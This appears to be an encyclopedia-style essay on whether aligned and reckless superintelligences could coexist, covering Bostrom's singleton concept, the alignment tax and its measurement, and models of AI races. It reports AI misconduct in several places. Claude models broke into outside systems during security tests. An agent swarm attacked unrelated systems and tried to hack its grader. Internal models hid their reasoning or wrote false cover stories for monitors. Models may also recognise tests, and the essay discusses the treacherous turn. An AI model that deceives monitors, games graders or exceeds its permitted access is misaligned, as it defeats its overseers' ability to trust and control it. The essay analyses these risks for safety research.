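# Can aligned and reckless superintelligences coexist? The alignment tax and the balance of power

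## What coexistence between aligned and reckless superintelligences would mean

Coexistence between aligned and reckless superintelligences is a possible future in which several AI systems far more capable than people exist at once. Some, the aligned ones, were built carefully to serve human interests, while the reckless ones were built without that care. The aligned systems hold enough power to keep protecting people. Whether such a future could last is disputed in AI safety. Much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

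### Superintelligence and alignment

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of systems acting together, that is far better than any human at almost all intellectual work, including strategy and research. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* says that many of the world's biggest companies are racing to build one. It uses a stricter definition, AI that "far exceeds the capability of the best humans across all domains". "Almost all" is safer because a very capable system may still have odd gaps. It could, for example, fail a child's puzzle and still plan better than any military staff. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that strange errors alone do not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence.

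Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, compared humans' position with that of gorillas. Other animals have stronger muscles than people, but people have cleverer brains, so the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. If machines become cleverer than people, the fate of humans would depend on machines in the same way. Humans would have the advantage, which gorillas never had, of building the machines themselves.

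Bostrom called the difficulty of using that advantage the control problem, though most people now speak of alignment. An aligned superintelligence reliably pursues what its human principals, the people on whose behalf it acts, would want after thinking the matter through, which may differ from the literal order they gave. In Bostrom's example of success, a woman whose machine is fully under control could hand it her savings to manage "costlessly and without conflicts of interest" and earn the same return as the machines earn on their own capital. Without such control, he expects the machines' share of the economy to gradually approach one hundred percent, even if the law protects human property.

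### One power or several

A singleton is a single agent or decision-making order with no effective rival. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) describes it as able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world democracy, a dictatorship or a friendly machine could qualify. Even a moral code could, if its followers favoured one another strongly enough that everyone else found it worth joining.

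A multipolar outcome is a lasting state in which no single agent controls the world. The contrast with an outcome in which one agent does, as people in AI safety now draw it, goes back to Bostrom's 2014 book. The book describes a multipolar outcome as a society with several competing superintelligent agencies and warns that it is "not necessarily attractive, nor long-lasting", so his definition did not require the outcome to last. Katja Grace, a researcher who ran a workshop on the subject, did require this. Grace (2015), in *Event*, wrote of futures in which society "persists in containing a large number of similarly influential agents". Her stricter usage suits the question of coexistence better, since almost any race includes a period with several competitors.

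*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes a sliding scale for the number of powers, from an oligopoly, in which a few AIs compete in a semi-stable balance, to a "fully diluted" world with almost infinitely many AIs.

Bostrom points out that the future under a singleton depends almost entirely on the singleton's values. Predicting a future with several powers also requires understanding how they interact, which game theory, economics and the theory of evolution can help explain. Rivalry may lead good systems to a bad outcome, and a bad system may behave tolerably because others restrain it.

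Bostrom's idea of a singleton includes some futures that most people would call coexistence. If an aligned power and a reckless one create a joint authority that can enforce a treaty against either of them, that authority is a singleton, even though both powers survive within it. If either power could still defy the treaty and survive, the world is multipolar. People living under the treaty might notice little difference from day to day, but their safety would depend on the enforcer in a singleton and on the strength of their own side in a multipolar world.

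### Two things that "reckless" can mean

A reckless superintelligence is one whose builders skipped the work of aligning it, so it may pursue goals of its own. "Reckless" here describes how the system was built, although in ordinary speech it describes someone who takes wild chances. A system that is willing to gamble with large-scale destruction is more clearly called "risk-accepting".

The years from 1945 to 1949, when the United States was the only nuclear power, show why the trait deserves its own name. Bostrom observes that the country could in theory have used its monopoly to form a singleton, by threatening or launching a first strike on any rival's nuclear programme, but it did not. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports his view that many of the things that keep humans from taking such a step would not restrain an artificial system. People, for example, are wary of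 staking all they own on an even chance of doubling it. A commenter on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's book, argued that the United States would probably have declined a gamble with a 50 percent chance of global hegemony and a 50 percent chance of destruction. An AI with no aversion to risk, no absolute moral prohibitions, and goals that extend across the whole reachable universe might accept it.

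Aversion to risk can make an agent less willing to start a war. Suppose an agent holds a fraction *s* of the world's resources and would keep it in peacetime. If it starts a war, it gains everything with probability *p* and otherwise loses everything. If the agent values resources in proportion to their amount, it fights whenever *p* is greater than *s*, so an agent with 30 percent of the world's resources would start a war it had a 50 percent chance of winning. If it values them by their square root, so that each further unit means less to it, it fights only when *p* is greater than √*s*. The agent with 30 percent would then need a chance of winning above about 55 percent, so it would not start that war.

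A superintelligence's willingness to take risks need not depend on how carefully it was built. A recklessly built system might have goals that modest resources would satisfy, and Bostrom expects such agents to prefer a guaranteed share of the future to a winner-takes-all struggle. Careful construction doesn't guarantee caution either. Bertrand Russell, who had spent years in anti-war movements, was among those who advocated launching or threatening a nuclear first strike in the 1940s. A superintelligence that faithfully served a principal with Russell's views at that time would be aligned and, quite possibly, willing to take risks.

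### Cases that strain the definitions

Some carelessly built systems may behave well. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a thought experiment in which alignment is pure luck, and each new system has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, there is a ten percent chance that it is aligned. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be what the two philosophers call "our aligned advocates", and they tentatively judge this outcome to be safer. The number of survivors matters, because with ten systems there is still a 35 percent chance that none is aligned, assuming that each system's alignment is independent of the others'. It would hardly be independent if the builders had copied one another's methods.

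A system of this kind was built recklessly but, by luck, acts as an ally. It does not count as aligned, because alignment requires reliability, and a period of good behaviour is weak evidence of that. A system with other aims has good reason to behave well while it is weak and may stop once it is strong, a possibility that Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

In the opposite case, a team does the safety work and fails. The resulting system is neither aligned nor, strictly, reckless, but it belongs with the reckless systems in any count of who could protect humans. Both sides could therefore exist even if every builder took care.

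A careful system that serves a tyrant is aligned under the definition, since it does what its principal wants. The tyrant might want something better on reflection, but the definition doesn't guarantee it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists human takeover, "by whoever controls superintelligence", as a danger separate from takeover by the AI itself. Bostrom illustrates this danger with an idea from the researcher Carl Shulman, who imagined a state that copies one loyal digital mind billions of times to staff its army, police and civil service. Such a state could use the same technique to enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarianism.

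Inoue, in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, misses this case. She sorts AI futures by Aristotle's two questions, who rules and for whose benefit, and groups an aligned singleton with the philosopher king and a misaligned one with the tyrant. This works only if "aligned" means aligned with humanity as a whole. If it means aligned with whoever gives the orders, knowing that a singleton is aligned doesn't tell us for whose benefit it rules.

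Last, suppose every superintelligence is aligned, but to rival states. There may still be a war, even with no reckless system. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity could end up as a "civilian casualty" of fighting between AI systems even when many of them are aligned. Bostrom notes that two nuclear rivals might both be better off without their bombs and yet fail to disarm, because neither can be sure that the other will comply. This case is a useful baseline because its dangers come from rivalry itself, and lowering the alignment tax would not remove them.

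### Three standards of success

People who say that aligned and reckless superintelligences could coexist may mean different things. The least demanding standard is that humans survive, though their lives could still be bleak. Bostrom describes a future in which people barely get by on savings or subsidies, surrounded by technology they cannot afford, and are gradually reduced to whatever still qualifies for a pension, perhaps "minimally conscious brains in vats".

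A stricter standard requires aligned systems to keep their share of the world's resources. If they begin with 30 percent, they should still have roughly 30 percent much later. They can grow richer and still fail this standard. Suppose humans and their aligned systems start with half of everything and double their holdings, while the other half grows a thousandfold. They would be twice as rich but own about 0.2 percent of the total. Whether that counts as a disaster depends on what the owners of the other 99.8 percent choose to do.

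The most demanding standard is that most of the future's value is secured, and whether it is met depends on what counts as valuable. If value grows in step with resources, aligned systems with a proportional 30 percent of resources secure only 30 percent of the value, unless their rivals also create something worth having. Their rivals might instead create something like the society Bostrom describes, which has economic miracles but no conscious being to enjoy them, "a Disneyland without children". If a good future needs only a modest amount of resources, a small share held securely could deliver nearly all of the value, and the proportional standard would be stricter than necessary.

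For the balance of power, coexistence means that aligned systems keep enough power to protect humans and a lasting share of resources, which may be smaller than the one they began with. This standard is stronger than survival but weaker than keeping a proportional share.

### Why a standoff is not yet an equilibrium

In a standoff, no party attacks because none currently expects to win. That balance can end when an ordinary shock, such as a new weapon, a lucky discovery or a bad year, changes those expectations. An equilibrium survives such shocks, and it persists because no party would do better by changing course while the others keep to theirs.

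Bostrom gives a reason to expect shocks even if two projects reach superintelligence a few days apart and neither can overcome the other at first. Research would then run much faster than before, perhaps thousands or millions of times faster, and the next great invention may take days or even minutes. A lead of a few days, harmless until then, could become a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to take complete control of the world. He adds that this would not happen if discoveries leaked to rivals correspondingly faster.

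The Cold War, the usual example of a standoff that held, lasted about four decades. If superintelligences thought a thousand times faster than humans, they could do forty years of research thinking in roughly two weeks. A one-year truce would have to withstand a thousand years' worth of new ideas for breaking it, although factories and rockets would not speed up nearly as much.

Peace can also fail slowly, without any attack. If the aligned superintelligences' share of resources falls a little every year, the world is moving toward some other state, even if it looks calm.

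### The main question

How small must the alignment tax (the extra cost of building aligned systems) be for a world with both kinds to meet each of these standards and keep meeting them? The first step is to measure the tax and identify what changes it and who bears it. The next is to work out whether a slight handicap would compound or fade over time. Aligned systems might escape the handicap by copying whatever works for their rivals, but copying may help less against threats and gambles, or in bargaining, and it may not protect humans, who need air and food. Even if peace holds, competition could erode the competitors' values. Most people who have studied a lasting mixture think it unlikely, and both their arguments and their critics' replies draw on all of these points.

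## What the alignment tax counts and how it is measured

The alignment tax includes any extra money, time or computing power that developers spend on making a system aligned, and any ability the system loses as a result. Some researchers call it the safety tax.

*Alignment Tax*, a reference page on the discussion site LessWrong, describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a good reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of a system's performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and no system. Even a tax of zero would not rule out reckless systems, because a builder might not know how to align a system or might not bother.

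### From extra time to a general cost

An early version of the idea counted the tax as extra development time. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expected alignment to need extra code and testing, and to rule out the fastest way of doing some things. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI as capable as a person at most intellectual work.) He imagined two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One hurries but takes enough care to have a better than 25 percent chance of success, while the other cuts every corner. He expected the careful project to take at least 50 percent or two years longer, whichever is less. On that estimate, a reckless project that needed one year would finish at least six months ahead.

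Yudkowsky argued mostly from analogy. Most of the cost of a rocket goes into making sure it doesn't explode, and NASA has paid about a hundred times the usual price per line for nearly bug-free code. These comparisons make a substantial delay plausible, since a very powerful AI, like a space probe, may have to work the first time. They don't support the figure of 50 percent in particular, since the NASA example alone would suggest far more.

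*Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020), the published version of a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, uses a broader notion of the tax, defining it as what is lost by insisting on aligned systems. Developers and governments can agree to accept the tax, or researchers can try to reduce it. If some builders refuse to accept it, those who do are still at a disadvantage, so a world that contains reckless systems depends heavily on reducing the tax.

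### Performance, development and delay

Jan Leike, who worked on aligning OpenAI's language model GPT-3, divides the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and money that go into alignment, such as researchers' time and payments to people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before the aligned model is ready.

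Leike's figures come from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. He guessed that developing it cost about 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost did not depend on the size of the model, so the same work on a larger model would have been a smaller share of the total. The process took about nine months the first time and about three months once the team could reuse its data and code.

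Leike measures lost performance by how much extra computing power the aligned model needs, while answering, to match the unaligned model's performance. If it needs T percent more, the tax is T percent. One way to use the extra power is "best-of-n", in which the model writes n answers and keeps the best. A model that always needs best-of-2 uses twice the computing power, so its tax is 100 percent. If a model needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 4 × 10 percent, or 40 percent. That is correct if the model first gives an ordinary answer, discards it and then writes four more. If the ordinary answer is one of the four, only three are extra and the tax is 30 percent.

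The conversion also shows why points on a test are a poor unit. Suppose a model solves a task with probability *q* on each independent attempt and can recognise a correct answer when it finds one. Its chance of success within *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To match a rival that succeeds with probability *p* in one attempt, it needs

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*).

Making up for a fall from 60 to 50 percent then takes about 32 percent more attempts, while making up for a fall from 99 to 89 percent, also ten points, takes about 109 percent more. If a model has lost a skill completely, so that *q* is zero, no number of attempts will make up for the loss.

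Whether a given tax is large depends on the competitive setting. Leike thought that even 10 percent might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch to a competitor. A laboratory that uses AI for its own alignment research could tolerate far more. If that research would otherwise cost 1 percent as much as developing the next model, a 1,000 percent tax would raise its cost to 11 percent.

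Daniel Kokotajlo had made similar distinctions earlier, in *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020), where he compares a system with its rivals on performance, cost and date of availability. Performance and availability correspond closely to Leike's performance tax and his delay. Kokotajlo's cost category is broader than Leike's because it includes running the system as well as building it.

He used the distinction to compare possible futures. If the first system past some threshold can improve itself very rapidly and take control, the outcome depends almost entirely on which project gets there first. A project whose system is twice as capable and half the price, but 100 days late, loses. If billions of AI agents gradually take over the economy, a delay matters little and the best combination of price and ability wins. In a decade of cold conflict between factions, he expected strategic ability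 to matter much more than low price. We therefore can't conclude much about coexistence from a single percentage for the alignment tax until we know which of these contests the systems are in. Extra computing power can make up for weaker answers in a slow economic contest, but not for a 100-day delay in a race to take control.

### The cost of the goals themselves

Even if engineers could point an AI at any goal without difficulty, some goals would put it at a greater disadvantage than others. For example, two superintelligences might each do exactly what their principals want, but one is forbidden to lie while the other may bluff whenever it helps. The honest one has fewer options in a negotiation, even though neither is held back by the difficulty of aligning it.

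Better alignment techniques would not remove this handicap and might even increase it, since a reliably honest system would never be dishonest when that would help. Kokotajlo raised the same worry, noting that at least one unaligned AI would be willing to cut ethical corners that aligned AIs would not. He added that the gains might be small, in which case they would matter only under extremely intense competition. Over a very long competition, however, even small gains might add up.

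People who train today's models rarely measure the two losses separately. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may get worse at mathematics as a side effect of the training method. The training also deliberately stops the model from doing some things that customers would have paid for.

### What researchers have measured

Most recent experiments use reasoning models, which are language models that write out a chain of thought before answering. Researchers test such a model, train it further to refuse harmful requests, and test it again. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax as max(0, *J*₀ − *J*₁), where *J*₀ and *J*₁ are the average scores on harmless reasoning tasks before and after the safety training. If the average score improves, the tax is zero.

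The table lists some of their results alongside those from *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) and *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The teams used different mixes of science, mathematics, coding and knowledge tests, so comparing the two scores in each row is more useful than comparing scores across rows.

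| Experiment | Model size (parameters) | Safety training | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion | Refusals with long reasoning | 63.4 | 56.3 |
| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion | Short, direct refusals | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion | Short, direct refusals | 57.8 | 18.5 |
| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion | The same refusals in the model's own words | 57.8 | 48.7 |
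| Sun and colleagues | 7 billion | Safety training mixed with reasoning practice | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| Sun and colleagues | 14 billion | Safety training mixed with reasoning practice | 73.4 | 73.8 |

Huang and colleagues trained their model on only 1,000 examples, which took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so the development tax in computing time was close to zero. Before the training, the model gave harmful answers to 60.4 percent of 1,000 test prompts. Training on refusals with long reasoning reduced this to 30.8 percent, and training on short refusals reduced it to 0.8 percent. Both kinds of training also imposed a performance tax by weakening the model's reasoning, although an earlier paper had reported that the longer refusals could improve reasoning on some tests. The short refusals lowered the model's reasoning score below the 40.8 it had before it learned to reason at length.

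By the formula above, the two models would need about 21 and 156 percent more attempts to regain the original score. The true figures are probably higher, because repeated attempts help little with questions that a model almost always gets wrong.

Much of this damage seems to come from the training method. Xie and colleagues suspected that the unfamiliar style of refusals written by other models was disrupting the model's reasoning. They asked the model to rephrase the training examples and trained it on its own versions. With the short refusals, this cut the loss from 39.3 points to 9.1, while the average safety score fell only from 99.5 to 96.3 percent. But on another dataset, STAR-1, rephrasing recovered only 3.4 of the 17.1 lost points, so style can't be the whole explanation.

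Sun and colleagues changed the training algorithm instead. At each step, it calculates one adjustment to make the model safer and another to improve its reasoning. When the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety adjustment that would make reasoning worse. The team describes the method as "effectively eliminating the safety tax", and the averages in the table support this if the tax is measured only by reasoning.

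Other results from the same experiments are less favourable. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on one coding test fell from 39.8 to 33.7, although gains on other tests offset most of this drop in the average. The share of harmless requests that a model refused rose from 4.7 to 22.3 percent, on tests that include harmless requests that look harmful. A 671-billion-parameter model's score for general knowledge fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

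The baseline is also a problem, because the method adds reasoning practice to the safety training, and a reckless builder could give its model the practice alone. Comparing the trained model with the original therefore probably understates the gap between two competitors. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) takes a view consistent with these results, that better methods reduce the tax but a slight loss remains.

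A release in October 2026 provided a rarer measurement, the effect of deliberately withholding a dangerous skill. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot was about to publish the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro (the numbers that let anyone run and modify it). According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company removed security-related material at two stages of training but kept ordinary coding tasks. It then tested whether the model could write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each task. A version trained with the security-related material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent.

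The failure rate doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent. By the formula, the released model would need about 42 percent more attempts to match the uncut one. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a competing open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent on the same test, above the released model and below the uncut one. On a standard test of ordinary coding, Kimi scored 65.7 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4. Kimi therefore codes well, but without the uncut version's score we can't tell whether the cuts reduced its coding ability.

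The hacking figure is the more relevant of the two to a balance of power. Moonshot's restraint makes misuse harder, but it also reduced a skill that defenders can use to find holes in their own software before an attacker does. An aligned superintelligence that gave up such skills might lose part of its defence.

### When alignment improves performance

Alignment can also make a system more useful, which gives a negative tax. InstructGPT is the standard example. Leike reports that human raters preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given a few worked examples. GPT-3 had only learned to continue text, and training InstructGPT to help users more than made up for its having less than a hundredth of the parameters. Leike notes that the comparison leaves out content restrictions, which may carry a tax of their own.

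Even if alignment makes models more useful, careful builders may still need protection from reckless ones, because a reckless builder also wants a useful product and can copy the techniques that improve it. Suppose one alignment technique makes a model 20 percent more useful and another, needed for safety, makes it 5 percent less useful. A careful builder uses both and ends up 14 percent ahead of the raw model, while a reckless one uses only the first and ends up 20 percent ahead. The careful builder's alignment tax is negative when measured against the raw model, but its model is still 5 percent less useful than its competitor's.

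The argument for a negative tax is stronger if nobody can separate the profitable part of alignment from the rest. A builder who wanted a useful system would then have to make it safe too, and aligned systems would face fewer reckless competitors. InstructGPT doesn't show whether the two can be separated, because following a user's instructions is only part of alignment, and it is the part with the most obvious commercial value.

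### The cost of knowing

A careful builder also has to find out whether its system is aligned before trusting it with power, while a reckless builder can skip this step. This part of the tax would remain even if alignment did not reduce performance.

Showing by testing alone that failures are rare takes many tests. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After a thousand clean tests, the rate could still be close to three in a thousand. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million clean tests, and those have to resemble real use. The calculation also fails if the model can tell when it is being tested and behaves differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's assessment of its own Claude models, lists this among its limitations, along with the chance that a model's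 tendencies change suddenly as it grows. The report's argument that misalignment poses little risk rests on eight main claims about matters such as what the models could do covertly and whether other safeguards would catch them.

Checking past behaviour can be laborious too, even when the question is narrow. During security tests, Claude models broke into real systems belonging to other organisations. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth, from January, which staff found in August. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first filter had flagged. The wider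 search found nothing else as serious, but that result depends partly on trusting Claude to review the conduct of Claude models.

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's argument about misalignment in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the safeguards or alignment training. Their review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

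That main reason would not apply to a superintelligence, whose abilities are by definition not limited in this way. Its builders would need direct evidence about its goals, and they would probably have to give outsiders much more access. METR had extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks were low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If similar doubts remain about a superintelligence, cautious principals may keep it away from weapons, money or the development of its successors, while a reckless rival lets its own system work with all three. Even a perfectly aligned system could then lose ground because its principals can't confirm that it is aligned.

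### From chatbots to superintelligence

The experiments on reasoning models mostly measure refusals, but a system can refuse every request for a bomb recipe while pursuing its own goals. A superintelligence that wanted what its principals want might need little separate training in refusal, and so might avoid the losses in the table. The tests also use short problems with known answers, whereas a struggle between superintelligences would depend more on research, strategy and security. A tax of 1 percent on school mathematics could accompany a much larger or smaller tax in those areas.

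Current methods may also stop working. InstructGPT depended on people who could judge which of two answers was better. Leike expects this to fail once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, so he warns against assuming that the fall from nine months to three will continue. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones. If he is right, a low alignment tax on today's models is weak evidence about the tax on their successors.

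Others expect more continuity between today's systems and superintelligences. In an exchange published in November in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026), Rohan Subramani thought it about 90 percent likely that today's systems try to do roughly what developers and users intend in the vast majority of cases. If they do, he thought it about 80 percent likely that this would remain true through early superintelligences. He still believed that the remaining cases could leave a risk of catastrophe above 10 percent, but Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant, did not accept that inference. If Subramani is right, much of the alignment tax for a superintelligence will come from removing failures too rare to appear in a test of 1,000 prompts.

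## What makes the tax rise or fall, and who pays it

The alignment tax can change as AI becomes more capable, and it also depends on how much risk developers accept. Each developer decides whether to pay it, usually based partly on what competitors are doing.

### The tax as a function of capability

*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) draws the tax as a curve. *C* is the total that developers have spent on making a technology more powerful, and *S* is the total they need to have spent on safety to keep a technology of that power safe. The tax is the ratio *S*/*C*, with both measured in the same unit, such as dollars or researcher-months. If capability has cost $100 billion and safety requires $10 billion, the tax is 10 percent. The safety tax function shows how this ratio changes as *C* grows.

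Some safety problems are "once-and-done". After builders had fire-resistant materials, they could use them in much larger buildings at little extra cost. If *S* stays at $10 billion while *C* grows from $100 billion to $1 trillion, the tax falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. Other problems are ongoing. In computer security, new infrastructure keeps giving attackers new ways in, so *S* keeps growing. Many problems are a mixture of the two. For example, error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but they always use a little extra capacity.

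Cotton-Barratt expects the tax on a dangerous technology to rise to a peak and then fall as the technology grows more powerful. A technology with little power needs little safety work. At technological maturity, when nothing important is left to discover, the tax settles at the level needed to apply known safety measures. In between, developers also have to do safety research. He allows that the tax could peak several times, or never rise above its long-run level if safety research finishes early.

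He looks at four features of the curve to judge how hard it would be for developers to coordinate on paying the tax. He guesses that the height of the peak matters most, followed by how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts and the long-run level. A tax that never exceeds 0.1 percent would be fairly easy to pay, while spending a thousand times as much on safety as on capability would take very serious coordination.

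A sudden rise in the tax is harder to pay for than it looks from the ratio. If the required tax goes from 10 to 30 percent of capability spending while that spending grows from $100 billion to $120 billion, required safety spending goes from $10 billion to $36 billion. Total spending then has to grow by $46 billion, and $26 billion of that, or 57 percent, has to go to safety. For coexistence, the long-run level of the tax may deserve to rank higher than fourth, because it determines how handicapped aligned systems are after they reach superintelligence, while the peak affects how many builders get there with an aligned system.

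Safety is a matter of degree, so there is a separate curve for each level of risk. Cotton-Barratt compares these curves to contours. The better engineers understand a hazard, the closer together the contours lie, and the less extra spending it takes to make the technology much safer. If the contours were far apart, a 10 percent tax might leave a 20 percent risk of disaster, while reducing the risk to 1 percent might take a 300 percent tax. A developer willing to accept the higher risk would then pay a thirtieth as much. For AI, the contours are probably far apart. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a November letter in which the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, told the prime minister there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend.

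The curve treats money as a substitute for time, but some safety work can't start until a certain kind of system exists, and some needs months of thought however many people work on it.

### Where the peak falls

For AI, Cotton-Barratt expects the peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. His argument has four main premises:

1. Systems about as good as people at research and strategy can do only limited harm, so keeping them safe is cheap. To threaten humanity, they would need to build up independent power, run a leading AI laboratory in secret, or steer the laboratory that made them while its staff watched for exactly that.
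2. At maturity, safe systems will be cheap. Some way of building a mind that does useful and safe thinking surely exists, and a mind built that way would need little supervision.
3. Much of the necessary knowledge will arrive before strong superintelligence. Moderately superintelligent systems will be dangerous enough to give people a lot of practice at alignment, and able enough to do much of the research.
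4. In the middle period, AI may automate capability research well before safety research. Before then, no field can get far ahead because people work at human speed. Afterwards, AI can do every kind of research, and progress depends largely on how people divide up the computing power.

He also expects people to agree more about the dangers by the time strong superintelligence arrives, which would make a high tax easier to bear. He is not very confident in this view.

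Events in 2026 give some reason to doubt the premise about early systems. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Such an attack would not end humanity, so the premise may be right about the very worst outcomes. But a developer that also wants to prevent lesser disasters needs to do a good deal of safety work before superintelligence.

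The premise about automation is more persuasive, although part of the argument for it, that AI could automate research unevenly, also means that safety research might get ahead. Cotton-Barratt expects safety research to fall behind because capability is easier to score. A test can show whether a new chip design is faster, but no comparable test shows whether a system would betray its principals. Safety research may also need philosophical judgement about which directions are safe.

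Reports from inside the laboratories support his point about scoring. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that some of the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Greater capability therefore makes safety harder to measure, while a speed test works as well as before. But AI already does some safety work on a large scale, as when Claude reviewed millions of transcripts for signs of break-ins. I expect capability research to get ahead by default, but developers can change that by choosing what their best models work on.

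The premise that the alignment tax will be small once the technology matures has the least support. If a safe and useful mind is possible, the tax is finite, but it could still be large, because the best safe design may be slower or need more resources than the best design without restrictions. Honest goals and the need to check a system's alignment might also keep adding to the tax after all the research is finished. However, a reckless superintelligence may face a tax of its own, because it has to align its successors if it wants them to share its goals. Competition depends on the difference between the two sides' taxes, which could be small even if the tax on safe systems is large.

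### How competition changes what developers pay

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers who race to build a dangerous technology. Each developer buys computing power at a price *r* per unit, using an amount *x* for performance and an amount *y* for safety. Its performance *p* and safety *s* are

*p* = *B* *x*ᵝ

*s* = *A* *y*ᵅ / *p*ᶿ

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how well each responds to extra computing power. The exponent θ represents the safety tax. When θ is high, better performance makes safety much harder to achieve.

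A developer's chance *q* of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. Its safety *s* is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90 percent chance. In the main version of the model any developer can cause a disaster, and σ, the chance that nobody does, is the product of the individual chances. The winner gets a prize of 1, and a disaster costs a developer *d*. Its expected payoff is

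*u* = σ*q* − (1 − σ)*d* − *r*(*x* + *y*).

Jensen and his colleagues used a computer to find the equilibria, in which no developer can gain by changing only its own spending. They checked their claims at many combinations of values but did not prove them mathematically.

Cheaper computing power lets developers buy more performance and safety, but it can also make a disaster more likely. Doubling *x* and *y* multiplies *s* by 2 to the power α − θβ. If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, a developer's chance of avoiding disaster falls from 90 to 86 percent. If θ is 0.5 instead, the chance rises from 90 to 91 percent. Among identical developers, cheaper computing power reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β.

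The same condition determines which side of Cotton-Barratt's peak the developers are on. To keep *s* constant, they have to increase *y* in proportion to *x* raised to the power θβ/α. The ratio of safety spending to performance spending therefore rises with performance when θ is greater than α/β. Cheaper chips make the race more dangerous while the tax is rising and safer once it is falling. The model keeps θ fixed, so it can describe only one side of the peak at a time.

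### Why helping the careful developer can backfire

An obvious remedy is to subsidise computing power for the more careful developer. In the model, a large enough subsidy works because competitors can no longer keep up, and the favoured developer can spend heavily on safety. This result assumes that developers value performance only as a way to win, and it would not strictly hold if they also wanted powerful AI sooner. The subsidy is also an odd route to coexistence, since it makes the world safe by leaving one developer with no effective competitor.

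A modest subsidy for the careful developer can make disaster more likely. Suppose the careful developer is the one that expects to lose more in a disaster. When a subsidy makes its computing power cheaper, its competitor cuts corners to keep up, and the careful developer may be unable to offset the added risk. For example, if each starts with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that both avoid it is 81 percent. If the subsidy raises the careful developer's chance to 95 percent but lowers its competitor's to 80 percent, the chance that both avoid disaster falls to 76 percent.

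Subsidising the less careful developer can work better. The subsidy puts that developer ahead, so it feels less pressure and spends more on safety, while the careful developer is reluctant to skimp on safety in response. In one of the team's examples, one developer would lose twice as much from a disaster as the other, and a 50% subsidy improved safety more at every value of θ when it went to the less careful developer. With other values for the productivity of safety and performance work, subsidising the careful developer improved safety more when θ was high.

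The answer also depends on why a developer is careful. If developers disagree about how hard safety is, and the less careful one thinks it's trivially easy, then helping the careful one is better when only the winner can cause a disaster. That isn't always true when every developer can cause one. A world with several superintelligences looks more like the second case, so the argument for simply backing the careful side is weaker there.

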